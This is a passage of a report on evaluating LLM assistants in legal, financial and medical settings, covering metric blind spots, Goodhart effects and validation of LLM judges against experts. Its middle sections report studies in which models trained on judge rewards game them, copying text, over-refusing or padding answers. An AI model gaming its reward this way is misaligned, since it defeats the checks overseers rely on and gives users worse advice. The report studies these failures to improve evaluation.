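In *Automated Call for Action*, Jurkevicius and Hsu (2026) built a check for one way of using the wrong legal authority. Their prototype screens pollution incidents at two Tata Steel coke plants in the Netherlands. For each incident, it retrieves permit conditions and writes a report for environmental inspectors. Some of the 42 conditions in its database apply to only one plant, and many use similar wording.

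The researchers generated reports on 74 incidents from March 2025 and scored the reports with Ragas and with a rubric that an LLM judge applied. They separately counted reports that cited a condition that applied only to the other plant. To identify these reports, they labelled each condition in advance with the plant it covers, using the names and emission points in its text. The table compares four ways of retrieving the conditions. Context precision measures whether relevant passages rank above less relevant ones.

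| Retrieval method | Reports citing the wrong plant's conditions | Factual faithfulness | Answer relevancy | Context precision | Judge's total, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic search, three conditions | 29.7% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 10.79 |
| Search by meaning and keywords, eight conditions | 58.1% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 10.55 |
| The same, with a second model re-ranking the results | 47.3% | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 10.78 |
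| The same, with the other plant's conditions moved to the bottom | 0% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 11.29 |

The second method cited the wrong plant's conditions in more than half of its reports, yet it scored almost the same on faithfulness as the method that never did. The wrong plant's conditions were in the retrieved text, so a report that quoted them accurately counted as faithful. The second method even scored slightly higher on context precision than the last method.

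The rubric was a little more sensitive. Its criterion for legal grounding required the judge to penalise permit conditions for the wrong plant, and the average on that criterion rose from 2.47 to 2.98 out of 3 once the error disappeared. But a reader could not have inferred from the 2.47 that 58% of the reports cited the wrong permit conditions, which a separate count made obvious.

The retrieval method and the check used the same plant labels, so the 0% shows only that the filter worked as designed. A report could still cite a condition for the right plant that had nothing to do with the incident. Jurkevicius and Hsu did not involve the environmental service and found no public record of which incidents its inspectors considered worth investigating, so the study does not show whether the reports would lead to good decisions.

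### Financial errors and how the scores treat them

Outdated documents can cause the same problem in financial advice as the overruled case does in legal advice. If a bank cuts its savings rate from 4.5% to 3.2% and the assistant retrieves last month's leaflet, an answer quoting 4.5% is fully faithful to the leaflet but overstates the rate by 1.3 percentage points.

Faithfulness judges can also make mistakes with arithmetic. Suppose a fund charges 1.5% a year, and an assistant tells a client investing £40,000 that the first-year charge is £60, when it is about £600. Neither figure appears in the fund's documents, so the judge has to do the calculation itself. It may accept the £60, or reject the correct £600 as unsupported, as Ragas did with arithmetic in Mohammadi's pilot.

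As in medicine, omitting a risk warning does not lower the faithfulness score, and including one may lower the answer relevancy score. The most serious error may be a recommendation that is accurate in every detail but unsuited to the client's circumstances.

### AuditKIT's seven checks

*A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) describes AuditKIT, a software library with seven checks for retrieval systems in regulated settings such as banking. The checks are scored without an LLM, using a dated copy of the document collection, a record of what the system retrieved, and a file describing each test case.

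| Check | What it tests | Financial error it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence-set recall | The search found a complete set of documents that is enough to answer the question | Missing risk warning, in part |
| Context retention | Those documents were still in the text the LLM received | Missing risk warning, in part |
| Freshness | The documents were current on the date of the decision | Stale figures |
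| Access compliance | The user had permission to see the documents | Disclosure of another client's information |
| Citation support | The cited passages exist and support the answer | Invented or misused sources |
| Numeric accuracy | The numbers in the answer are right | Arithmetic errors and some stale figures |
| Abstention | The system declined exactly when the question was unanswerable | Guessing |

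The first two checks can show that a document containing the risk warning reached the LLM, but not that the LLM passed the warning on to the client. None of the seven checks measures whether a recommendation suits the client.

Several of the checks are also not reference-free. Numeric accuracy requires the correct answer, abstention requires someone to decide beforehand which questions are answerable, and evidence-set recall requires a list of sufficient documents. Freshness requires no reference answer, but it depends on accurate records of when each document took effect and when it was replaced. The checks save the cost of a judge and avoid its biases, but a bank still has to pay experts to prepare the cases.

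Arora and colleagues report no results for the seven checks in their case studies. One study illustrates how hard financial figures are to score. Two models answered 100 questions about the chip company Nvidia's annual report. An LLM judge scored them 0.83 and 0.87 for factual correctness, but a simple program found the right number in only 38% and 41% of their answers.

The study does not establish how many answers were right, and someone would have to read them to find out. It therefore cannot show that the judge missed most of the errors. The program compared only the first number in each text, and treated "$26.97 billion" and "26,974 million" as different. The judge was a small, old Llama model that nobody had checked against human ratings.

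### LLM judges compared with finance professionals

Few studies compare the judgments of finance professionals with those of LLM judges, and those that do are small. *Fund2Persona* (2026) tested AI advisers modelled on the published documents of investment funds. Five finance professionals and ten people with investment experience each compared ten pairs of personalised advice. In a separate task, each chose the best of several market commentaries ten times.

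| Task | Agreement with the LLM judges | Expected by chance | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better advice | 78.7% | 50% | 0.57 |
| Choosing the best commentary | 52.7% | 20% | 0.41 |

The last column shows kappa, calculated from the published figures. Agreement is clearly better than chance, but two-thirds of the raters were not professionals, and the results combine both groups. The raters also chose between answers, so they could prefer one piece of advice to another without considering either suitable.

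*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) compared three judge models with eight experts on investment research reports. The experts and judges rated how comprehensive and coherent each report was, how good its assumptions were, and how deep its analysis went. The researchers chose GPT-5 as their judge because it matched the experts best. Grading one report took a person tens of hours, so they had good reason to want an automatic judge. However, these reports are for professional investors and do not advise a particular client.

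*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) uses a better design for testing advice. Participants took on an investor's profile, discussed several assets with an LLM adviser and ranked the assets by how likely they were to invest in each. The researchers compared each ranking with an expert's ranking for the same profile. They also asked participants how useful and trustworthy they found the adviser, so they could check whether people can tell good advice from bad.

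None of these finance studies compares faithfulness or answer relevancy with a professional's opinion of whether advice is suitable. Finance therefore has even less evidence than law, where at least one study has compared these metrics with lawyers' judgments on contracts. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends treating judge scores in finance as diagnostic evidence, calibrating them against human ratings, and, when judges disagree strongly, sending the answer to an expert instead of averaging the scores.

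### An unsuitable recommendation with high scores

Suppose a bank's client has £80,000 that she needs in two years to pay off her mortgage. The bank has this on file, along with her statement that she is comfortable with risk. She asks the bank's assistant, "Which of your funds has grown the most, and would it suit someone who is happy to take risks?"

The assistant retrieves the current factsheets and replies: "The Global Growth Fund has grown the most, by 9% a year over ten years. It invests only in shares and suits people who are happy to take risks. Its value can fall sharply, and you should plan to hold it for at least five years."

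The factsheets support all of this, and the reply includes a risk warning. But if the fund fell by 30% before the mortgage payment was due, she would have £56,000 and be £24,000 short. A good adviser would have said something like: "The Global Growth Fund has grown the most, but it doesn't suit you. You need this money in two years to pay off your mortgage, and the fund is meant for at least five. A fixed-term savings account would be safer."

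Each reply contains about six claims. If the context includes the factsheets but not the client's file, the scores would probably be close to these:

| | Unsuitable reply | Suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ragas faithfulness | 6/6 = 1.0 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| DeepEval faithfulness, default setting | 6/6 = 1.0 | 6/6 = 1.0 |
| Answer relevancy | High | High or slightly lower |

The suitable reply scores lower on Ragas because the factsheets don't include the client's mortgage, her deadline, the savings account or the conclusion that the fund is wrong for her. Adding her file to the context would raise that score, but the unsuitable reply would still get 1.0. That reply could also pass all seven AuditKIT checks, since its sources are current and its numbers are right.

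A simple rule would catch this mistake by comparing the fund's five-year minimum holding period with the client's two-year deadline. Like the plant labels in the Dutch study, the rule tests whether a source applies to the case. Other parts of suitability, such as how large a loss a client could absorb, need more judgement, and a professional would have to decide what to check.

LLMs do make the mistake in the example. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that LLMs based their investment advice mainly on the client's stated risk tolerance and largely ignored the rest of the client's situation. Professional standards require an adviser to consider both the client's willingness to take risk and their capacity to bear it, which depends on income, savings, and when they need the money.

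Stated risk tolerance is also an unstable basis for advice. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) cites a US survey in which 41% of households gave a different answer to a question about risk two years later. The researchers asked seven LLMs to advise 800 real households, changing only that answer. When a household's answer had changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by 0.6 to 4.2 points. The same household could therefore receive two very different recommendations, both faithful to the documents and relevant to the question.

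## How optimising for a metric changes what it measures

A faithfulness score is most informative when nobody has tried to raise it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If engineers spend months raising the score from 0.85 to 0.95, the advice may have improved, or they may only have found changes that raise the score without improving the advice.

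Picking the prompt with the highest score is enough to inflate that score. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts that all produce equally good advice, and chance moves each prompt's score with a standard deviation of two points. On average, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 3.7 points too high. Testing the chosen prompt on new questions removes this error, but not a systematic error such as a judge's preference for long answers.

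Developers have four ways to raise a score without improving the advice. They can change the answers, train the model on the judge's verdicts, choose the test questions, or choose the judge, its prompt or the pass mark after seeing results. A team can end up doing all of these without bad intent if it keeps whatever raises the score. Some people also manipulate judges deliberately. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that text that adds no substance can raise a score.

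### Changing the answers

Suppose a patient asks an assistant how to take metformin, a diabetes drug. The answer makes 20 claims, and the passages its search retrieved support 17 of them. The other three are that the tablets are usually white, that doctors have prescribed the drug since the 1950s, and that she should stop taking it and call her doctor if she is vomiting and can't keep fluids down. The warning is correct, but the search did not retrieve the passage that contains it.

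The table shows how several changes would affect the score under the Ragas rule.

| Change | Faithfulness | Is the warning still there? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17/20 = 0.85 | Yes |
| Delete the three unsupported claims | 17/17 = 1.00 | No |
| Replace the answer with ten sentences copied from the context | 10/10 = 1.00 | No |
| Add 20 supported claims about storage and ingredients | 37/40 = 0.925 | Yes, but harder to find |
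| Fetch the passage that contains the warning | 18/20 = 0.90 | Yes |

Fetching the missing passage is the best of these changes, but it raises the score least. Deleting the unsupported claims gives a perfect score, even though it removes the information the patient most needed.

Padding an answer with safe material raises its score, but answers that are longer for other reasons often score lower. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) found in *TrueBrief*, a JPMorgan study, that faithfulness fell as summaries grew longer, because a longer summary has more chances to include something false. A developer who always keeps the most faithful version may therefore choose the least informative one.

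### Training on the judge's verdicts

Developers can also automate the search for higher scores with reinforcement learning. A model writes several answers to each question, a judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored well. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias in a judge's score while true quality stalls or falls.

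In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to maximise the share of its sentences that the retrieved passages supported. The table shows results on general-knowledge questions with known short answers. The last column uses direct text matching, so it doesn't depend on a judge.

| Training | Faithfulness | Text copied | Average words | Refusals | Correct answers |
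|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Faithfulness only | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Training for faithfulness alone produced a nearly perfect score, mainly because the model copied more and wrote much less. Before training, the sentences the model wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied, so copying was an easy way to score well. When Pham and colleagues penalised copying, the model instead declined almost two-thirds of the questions. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that a model learned to avoid errors by giving brief, uninformative answers.

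Pham and colleagues then changed the reward to credit only supported sentences that the model had written itself and that did more than restate the question. Across four models and five sets of questions, faithfulness averaged 90.6%, compared with 92.7% for training on ordinary faithfulness with the drift penalty. But in a blind comparison of 75 pairs of answers, human annotators preferred the new method's answer in 28 and the other method's in 14. A buyer who compared only the faithfulness scores would have chosen the method whose answers people liked less. However, models trained with the new method refused less often when the passages did not contain the answer, which is a drawback for high-stakes advice.

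### Training on medical rubrics

Training can also exploit rubrics written for each question. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports training Qwen3-4B, a small model, on medical questions, giving it points for each criterion an answer met. Its score on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of HealthBench criteria, which physicians wrote to check whether a reply gets the main decision right.

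When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

The researchers attribute the fall to the way the reward is calculated, by adding up points. A reminder to drink fluids can score as much as a correct decision about urgency, and it is much easier to produce. They tested this explanation by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, while a harmless paraphrase changed it by about one point.

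Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% barely improved their score on the physicians' criteria. Grouping the rubric's criteria, so that an answer earned points only if it met every criterion in a group, raised that score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models then checked the judges' verdicts.

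With the weak judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Among the criteria that the weak judge newly counted as met, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The stronger judge didn't fix the gaps in the rubric. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric to compare answers, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.10 for relevance. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to rewarding the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and little went to penalising errors.

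LLMs supplied the independent ratings in both medical studies, so clinicians might judge the answers differently. On a multiple-choice medical exam, which needs no judge, Qwen3-4B's score fell only from 65.2% to 62.6% after the rubric training. This suggests the model lost little medical knowledge, although its advice became harder to use.

### When rubric training helps

Training on a judge's verdicts can also produce improvements that experts recognise. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, using a copy of the original model as the judge. Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans and preferred the trained model's for 70% of the research goals. The researchers had limited the length of the plans because early versions grew much longer, and used the experts only for the final evaluation.

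People may see a smaller improvement than LLM judges do. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a majority of LLM judges preferred the trained model's answer in 63.3% of comparisons and the original model's in 13.3%. For human raters, who did not know which model had written each answer, the figures were 50.7% and 8.7%. The test was small and the raters were not experts, but they agreed with the LLM judges that the answers had improved.

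In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 111 physicians corrected rubrics for 7,034 medical questions. Training on this material raised another small Qwen model's score on HealthBench's hardest questions from 5.2% to 22.9%. This is encouraging because the test questions were separate from the training material. But an LLM judge applied the scoring criteria, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that a HealthBench score can rise while answers get worse on physicians' main concerns.

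How a developer uses a rubric also matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also reports training Qwen3-4B to imitate sample answers supplied with the same rubrics. The model's score on the physicians' criteria rose from 54.1 to 66.3, so the material itself did not cause the fall under reinforcement learning.

### Choosing the test questions

A developer can raise an average by removing difficult questions. If an assistant averages 0.95 on 90 questions and 0.40 on ten that its sources can't fully answer, its overall score is 0.895. Removing those ten raises it to 0.95. There may be a good reason to exclude them, such as when the assistant refuses to answer and so makes no factual claims, but the higher score doesn't measure how the assistant handles such questions.

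The choice of tests can also determine whether a change looks like progress. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested several additions to the prompts of two small models. Stricter instructions about output format helped both models extract information. But adding generic rules to one model's prompt reduced the number of RAG answers that passed citation and content checks from 26 to 9 out of 30. A team that tested only extraction would have missed this drop.

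When developers train and test a model on the same questions, memorisation can also raise its score without improving its medical advice. In a pilot, Lyu and colleagues trained a model on answers written to satisfy the rubrics for 3,000 HealthBench questions. Its score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but it made no lasting gain on 2,000 held-out questions.

### Choosing the judge, prompt or pass mark afterwards

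The judge's prompt can change a score, just as the choice of judge did in the Rwandan study. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models classify 600 question-answer pairs as accurate or inaccurate. Detailed prompts reduced the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. The judges' overall accuracy rarely changed much, so a developer could justify using either a strict judge or a lenient one.

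A developer can also raise the reported pass rate by choosing the pass mark after seeing the scores. If 88 of 100 answers score at least 0.7 and 94 score at least 0.6, choosing 0.6 instead of 0.7 raises the rate from 88% to 94%.

*Prompt-Hacking* (2025) compares this behaviour to p-hacking, in which researchers adjust an analysis until it gives a statistically significant result. Developers can do this unintentionally, even if every fault they fix in the judge's prompt is real. They have more reason to look for faults when their product scores badly, so the faults that remain will tend to be ones that inflate its score.

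### Countermeasures and their limits

A developer can train against one judge and evaluate with another, held-out judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) had both the training judge and a stronger judge from another company grade the model's answers every 20 training steps. If one judge is always more lenient, the gap between their scores stays constant, so it is a sign of gaming when the training judge's score rises while the other's falls.

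A held-out judge can still share errors with the training judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the measured loss of quality was smaller with a judge from the same family as the training judge than with an unrelated one. Using a judge from another company also won't reveal what a rubric omits if that judge uses the same rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with their panel.

Keeping test questions secret prevents a model from memorising them and engineers from adjusting prompts to suit them, but it doesn't correct a biased judge. The questions also lose their value if developers repeatedly use the results to choose between versions, even if they never see the questions.

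**Paired metrics.** Two metrics can limit gaming if an easy way to raise one lowers the other. Lakara and colleagues averaged faithfulness with completeness so that a very short summary could not get the top score. Completeness added information, since two untrained models of different sizes scored 0.91 and 0.95 on faithfulness but both scored 3.30 out of 5 on completeness. However, their judge needed a reference summary to rate completeness.

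A poorly chosen second metric can make matters worse. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a model with several rewards. They measured precision, the share of the model's claims that a web search supported, and how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original's.

| Reward | Precision | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 50.0% |
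| Precision | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of supported facts | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 54.4% |

Rewarding the number of facts encouraged the model to add true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes briefly identified him and then gave a long account of immigration law. Rewarding relevance largely solved the problem in this case, but *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that irrelevant facts still raised the reward in a similar method, because its relevance term had too little weight.

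Pairing worked better in *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026), where the developers rewarded summaries for including the right medical concepts and penalised them for including wrong ones. A separate judge found fabricated content in at most 0.25% of the claims in summaries from the two main systems, so the models had not simply filled the summaries with medical terms. This reward also relied on reference summaries written by an LLM.

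A developer can fix the analysis plan in advance by recording the questions, exclusions, judge, prompt and pass mark before running the test. This prevents the developer from changing them afterwards to get a better result, but it only helps if they haven't already tried the alternatives in private. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to repeat the analysis on the next eligible model to be released, which nobody can have tested beforehand. If that model is used as the judge, it may be stricter or more lenient than the old one, so the pass mark may no longer mean the same thing. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) recommends reporting results from several models and prompts, which would show readers how much the conclusion depends on the choice of model and prompt. A fixed plan doesn't make the metric valid, since deleting the metformin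 warning would raise the faithfulness score under any plan.

Experts reviewing samples never used in development can notice a missing warning or a buried referral even if no metric checks for it. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) kept the test questions and judges out of a research assistant's training, then had people compare 30 pairs of reports without knowing which system wrote them. The reviewers preferred the new system on all three criteria, which makes it less likely that the gains came from optimising for a particular judge.

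Once developers use experts' comments to fix a product's faults, the sample those experts rated is no longer an independent test. The developers need new questions and fresh ratings to show that the product has improved more generally. In the Rwandan study, each clinician's rating cost $9.17. At that rate, having two clinicians rate 200 new answers would cost about $3,700. Specialists elsewhere may charge far more, which limits how often a developer can repeat the test.

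## Validating a metric against expert review

Developers can't afford to have experts rate every answer, but they can have experts rate a sample and measure how often an LLM judge reaches the same verdicts. If it does well enough, they can use it on the rest. A sound validation has seven steps:

1. Define the errors that would harm a user.
2. Sample real questions.
3. Have several experts rate the answers independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts.
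4. Measure how well the experts agree with one another, and settle the cases on which they differ.
5. Compare the judge with the experts separately for each criterion.
6. Choose a pass mark on one part of the rated sample and test it on another.
7. Repeat the comparison after any change to the judge, its prompt or the system it rates.

### Defining harm and collecting ratings

Suppose a hospital wants to validate a judge for an assistant that answers patients' questions about medicines. The hospital might define an answer as unsafe if it gives a wrong dose, misses a dangerous interaction such as ibuprofen with warfarin, or fails to tell someone with signs of internal bleeding to seek emergency care. An answer that gets the colour of a tablet wrong would be inaccurate but safe. If the hospital doesn't write down its definition before the rating starts, each expert will use a different one.

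The questions should be a random sample of what patients type, including vague and incomplete messages. Before launch, a supervised pilot can supply these questions.

The experts shouldn't know which version of the assistant wrote an answer, what their colleagues thought of it, or what the judge decided. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the rating form displayed the judge's verdict, which can make raters more likely to agree with it. Two sets of labels agreed closely in a check, but the check had only a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point effect.

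### When experts disagree

Experts also disagree with one another, so a developer might object that a judge shouldn't have to match them. The disagreement is large. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026), 15 doctors and pharmacists rated 250 items, 200 of them AI-generated, on ten criteria such as accuracy, safety and completeness. For each criterion, they used a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" or chose "not applicable". Across the study's four tasks, two raters chose the same option only 30.8% to 53.4% of the time.

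Much of this disagreement was about degree. When the researchers merged "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree", the match rate rose to between 59.3% and 79.6%, so at least a fifth of the paired ratings still conflicted.

The rating method may have contributed to the disagreement among raters. The instructions told each rater to imagine an expert's ideal answer and compare the output with it. Only three of the 15 felt very confident doing this, and eight felt "somewhat confident". Raters who imagine different ideal answers will disagree about what is missing, so a shared list of required content would probably help. Thirteen raters found a training meeting with worked examples helpful.

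Some disagreement is error. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to sort 30 written cases into three categories of cardiovascular risk, following European guidelines. The clinicians' kappas with the reference standard ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, and the kappa for all their ratings combined was 0.52. The individual kappas are imprecise because there were only 30 cases, but the range is very wide.

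Three senior cardiologists set the reference standard by adjudication, rating each of the 30 cases independently and then discussing the three on which their final categories differed until they reached a consensus. There is good evidence that they got most of the categories right. In 20 of the cases, the guidelines base the category on a published risk formula. When the researchers applied that formula to patient details extracted by AI models, the results agreed with the cardiologists' categories, with kappas of 0.85 to 0.90. The clinicians with low kappas had therefore probably made mistakes, and a judge that agreed with them would have been wrong too.

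To adjudicate an assistant's answers, two or more experts rate each answer, and a panel discusses those on which they differ. Li and colleagues' review of LLM judges in healthcare, which proposes a framework called MedJUDGE, recommends structured discussion over a simple majority vote. In a discussion, the only expert who noticed a drug interaction can point it out instead of being outvoted. The developer should also publish how closely the original ratings agreed, because the final consensus doesn't show how difficult the cases were.

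Experts sometimes still disagree after training and discussion. Li and colleagues would treat this as genuine clinical uncertainty and report a range instead of forcing a consensus. If experts often still disagree on one criterion, nobody can validate a judge on it, since almost any verdict would match some expert's. The developer can then replace a vague criterion such as "complete" with a list of required warnings, or leave the decision to people.

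### Comparing the judge with a single expert

Individual experts don't match the adjudicated verdicts perfectly, so it may be unreasonable to expect a judge to. A more realistic standard is for the judge to match them about as well as one typical expert does.

Developers often support this claim by reporting no significant difference between the judge and the experts, but a study with too few answers may miss a real difference. A non-inferiority test is stricter because the developer fixes a margin beforehand, and the judge passes only if the data show that it is unlikely to be worse than an expert by more than that margin.

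*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out one expert at a time, then compares how well that expert and the LLM judge each match the remaining experts. The test requires the same experts to rate every answer, which busy specialists may not have time for. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its software draws, for example, three expert ratings for each answer, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how the panel's agreement changes. It repeats this on many random resamples of the answers.

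By default, the judge may increase the panel's disagreement by at most 10%. If the experts' chance-corrected agreement is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the test has to show that agreement stays above 0.56 with the judge on the panel.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 LLMs on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The LLMs passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations (35%), or 95 (47%) when each used its best prompt. The 47% is probably somewhat too high, since it depends on picking the prompt after seeing the results. About 100 items were often enough for the test. But if 2% of an assistant's answers are unsafe, 100 answers will contain only about two unsafe ones, which is too few to show how a judge handles them.

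Matching a typical expert is also a low standard when typical experts do badly. In the cardiovascular study, matching one would mean a kappa of about 0.52. The developer therefore also needs to measure the judge against the adjudicated verdicts, one criterion at a time.

### What the error rates mean in practice

Suppose the hospital's assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 200 (2%) are unsafe. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.90, so it flags 180 of the unsafe answers and 980 of the 9,800 safe ones. The total is 1,160 flagged answers (11.6%), nearly six times the true rate of unsafe answers. Pharmacists who checked every flagged answer would find that about one in six or seven was unsafe, and the 20 unsafe answers the judge missed would reach patients.

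Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. The share of answers that the judge flags is

flagged = sensitivity × unsafe + (1 − specificity) × (1 − unsafe)

where "unsafe" is the true share of unsafe answers. Solving for that share gives

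unsafe = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the hospital, this is (0.116 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.016 / 0.80 = 0.02, which is correct.

The formula works only if the error rates are right. Suppose the developer measured sensitivity on obvious errors, but it is only 0.50 on the subtler errors the assistant actually makes.

| | True sensitivity 0.90 | True sensitivity 0.50 |
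|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers flagged | 180 | 100 |
| Safe answers flagged | 980 | 980 |
| Total flagged | 1,160 | 1,080 |
| Unsafe answers that pass | 20 | 100 |
| Estimated unsafe rate, assuming 0.90 | 2% | 1% |

The weaker judge makes the assistant look twice as safe, while five times as many unsafe answers reach patients.

Small errors in specificity also matter, because nearly all the answers are safe. If the true specificity is 0.89 instead of 0.90, the judge flags 1,258 answers and the formula returns 3.2% instead of 2%. In an extreme case from *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one set of recommendations was estimated from three labels. Three of the four corrected rates came out below zero, which is impossible for a rate.

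### How many answers experts need to rate

If experts review 300 random answers and find no unsafe ones, the true rate of unsafe answers could still be about 1%. At that rate, a sample of 300 would contain no unsafe answers about 5% of the time (0.99^300), and an assistant that gives 10,000 answers a month would give about 100 unsafe ones. To rule out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, experts would have to review about 3,000 random answers and find none unsafe.

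Measuring sensitivity takes more work, because only unsafe answers count. The number needed for a 95% interval of a given width is approximately

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / d²

where s is the expected sensitivity and d is the margin on either side. For a sensitivity of 0.90 and a margin of 5 points, n = 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138.

| Margin around a sensitivity of 0.90 | Unsafe answers needed | Random answers needed if 2% are unsafe |
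|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | 1,750 |
| 5 points | 138 | 6,900 |
| 3 points | 384 | 19,200 |

Two ratings for each of 6,900 answers would cost about $127,000 at the $9.17 per rating that Williams and colleagues reported in Rwanda.

Seeding errors lets the developer estimate the judge's sensitivity with far fewer answers. Experts insert known errors, such as a tenfold overdose or a deleted warning, into safe answers, and the developer counts how many the judge flags. With 138 seeded errors, the sensitivity estimate is as precise as it would be with 6,900 random answers.

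An estimate based on seeded errors covers only the kinds of error that the experts thought of. An LLM's natural errors may be harder to spot, because they tend to fit the surrounding text. Seeded errors also can't be used to measure how often the assistant makes mistakes, or to measure specificity, which requires a sample of ordinary safe answers.

Experts can check for these problems by rating a random sample of answers that the judge passed. In the hospital example, 500 such answers would contain about one unsafe answer if the judge's sensitivity were 0.90, and five or six if it were 0.50. Finding six would be a strong sign that the judge does worse on natural errors than on seeded ones.

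### Correcting a large set of judge scores

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a small expert sample to correct a judge's scores on a much larger set. Suppose experts rate a random 500 of the 10,000 answers and find 11 unsafe, or 2.2%. The judge flags 60 of the same 500, or 12.0%, so it overstates the rate by 9.8 points. It flags 11.6% of all 10,000 answers, and subtracting the 9.8 points gives a corrected estimate of 1.8%.

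A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it in a form equivalent to

estimate = expert rate + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the expert-rated answers)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and the estimate is 2.2% + (11.6% − 12.0%) = 1.8%. With λ = 0, the judge does not affect the estimate. PPI++ chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise.

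The gain can be very small when unsafe answers are rare. The table gives approximate 95% margins for the hospital's judge if the true rate is 2% and experts rate 500 answers.

| Method | Margin around 2% |
|---|---|
| Experts' ratings alone | 1.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 3.4 points |
| PPI with λ = 1 | 2.7 points |
| PPI++ | 1.2 points |

Two of the methods do worse than the experts alone, and PPI++ does only slightly better. The judge's 980 false alarms add so much noise that its verdicts on the other 9,500 answers provide little information.

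*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb based on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's scores and people's. A judge is worth using for this purpose if ρ² is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The hospital's judge has a ρ² of only 0.12. If 30% of answers were unsafe instead of 2%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a ρ² of 0.60, and 200 expert ratings would be as informative as nearly 500 without the judge. PPI is therefore more useful for common faults, such as incomplete answers, than for rare dangerous ones.

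PPI needs the expert-rated answers to be a random sample of the answers being scored, so a developer can't use seeded errors for it. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the rated sample contains a different share of unsafe answers, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Neither method identifies which passed answers are unsafe.

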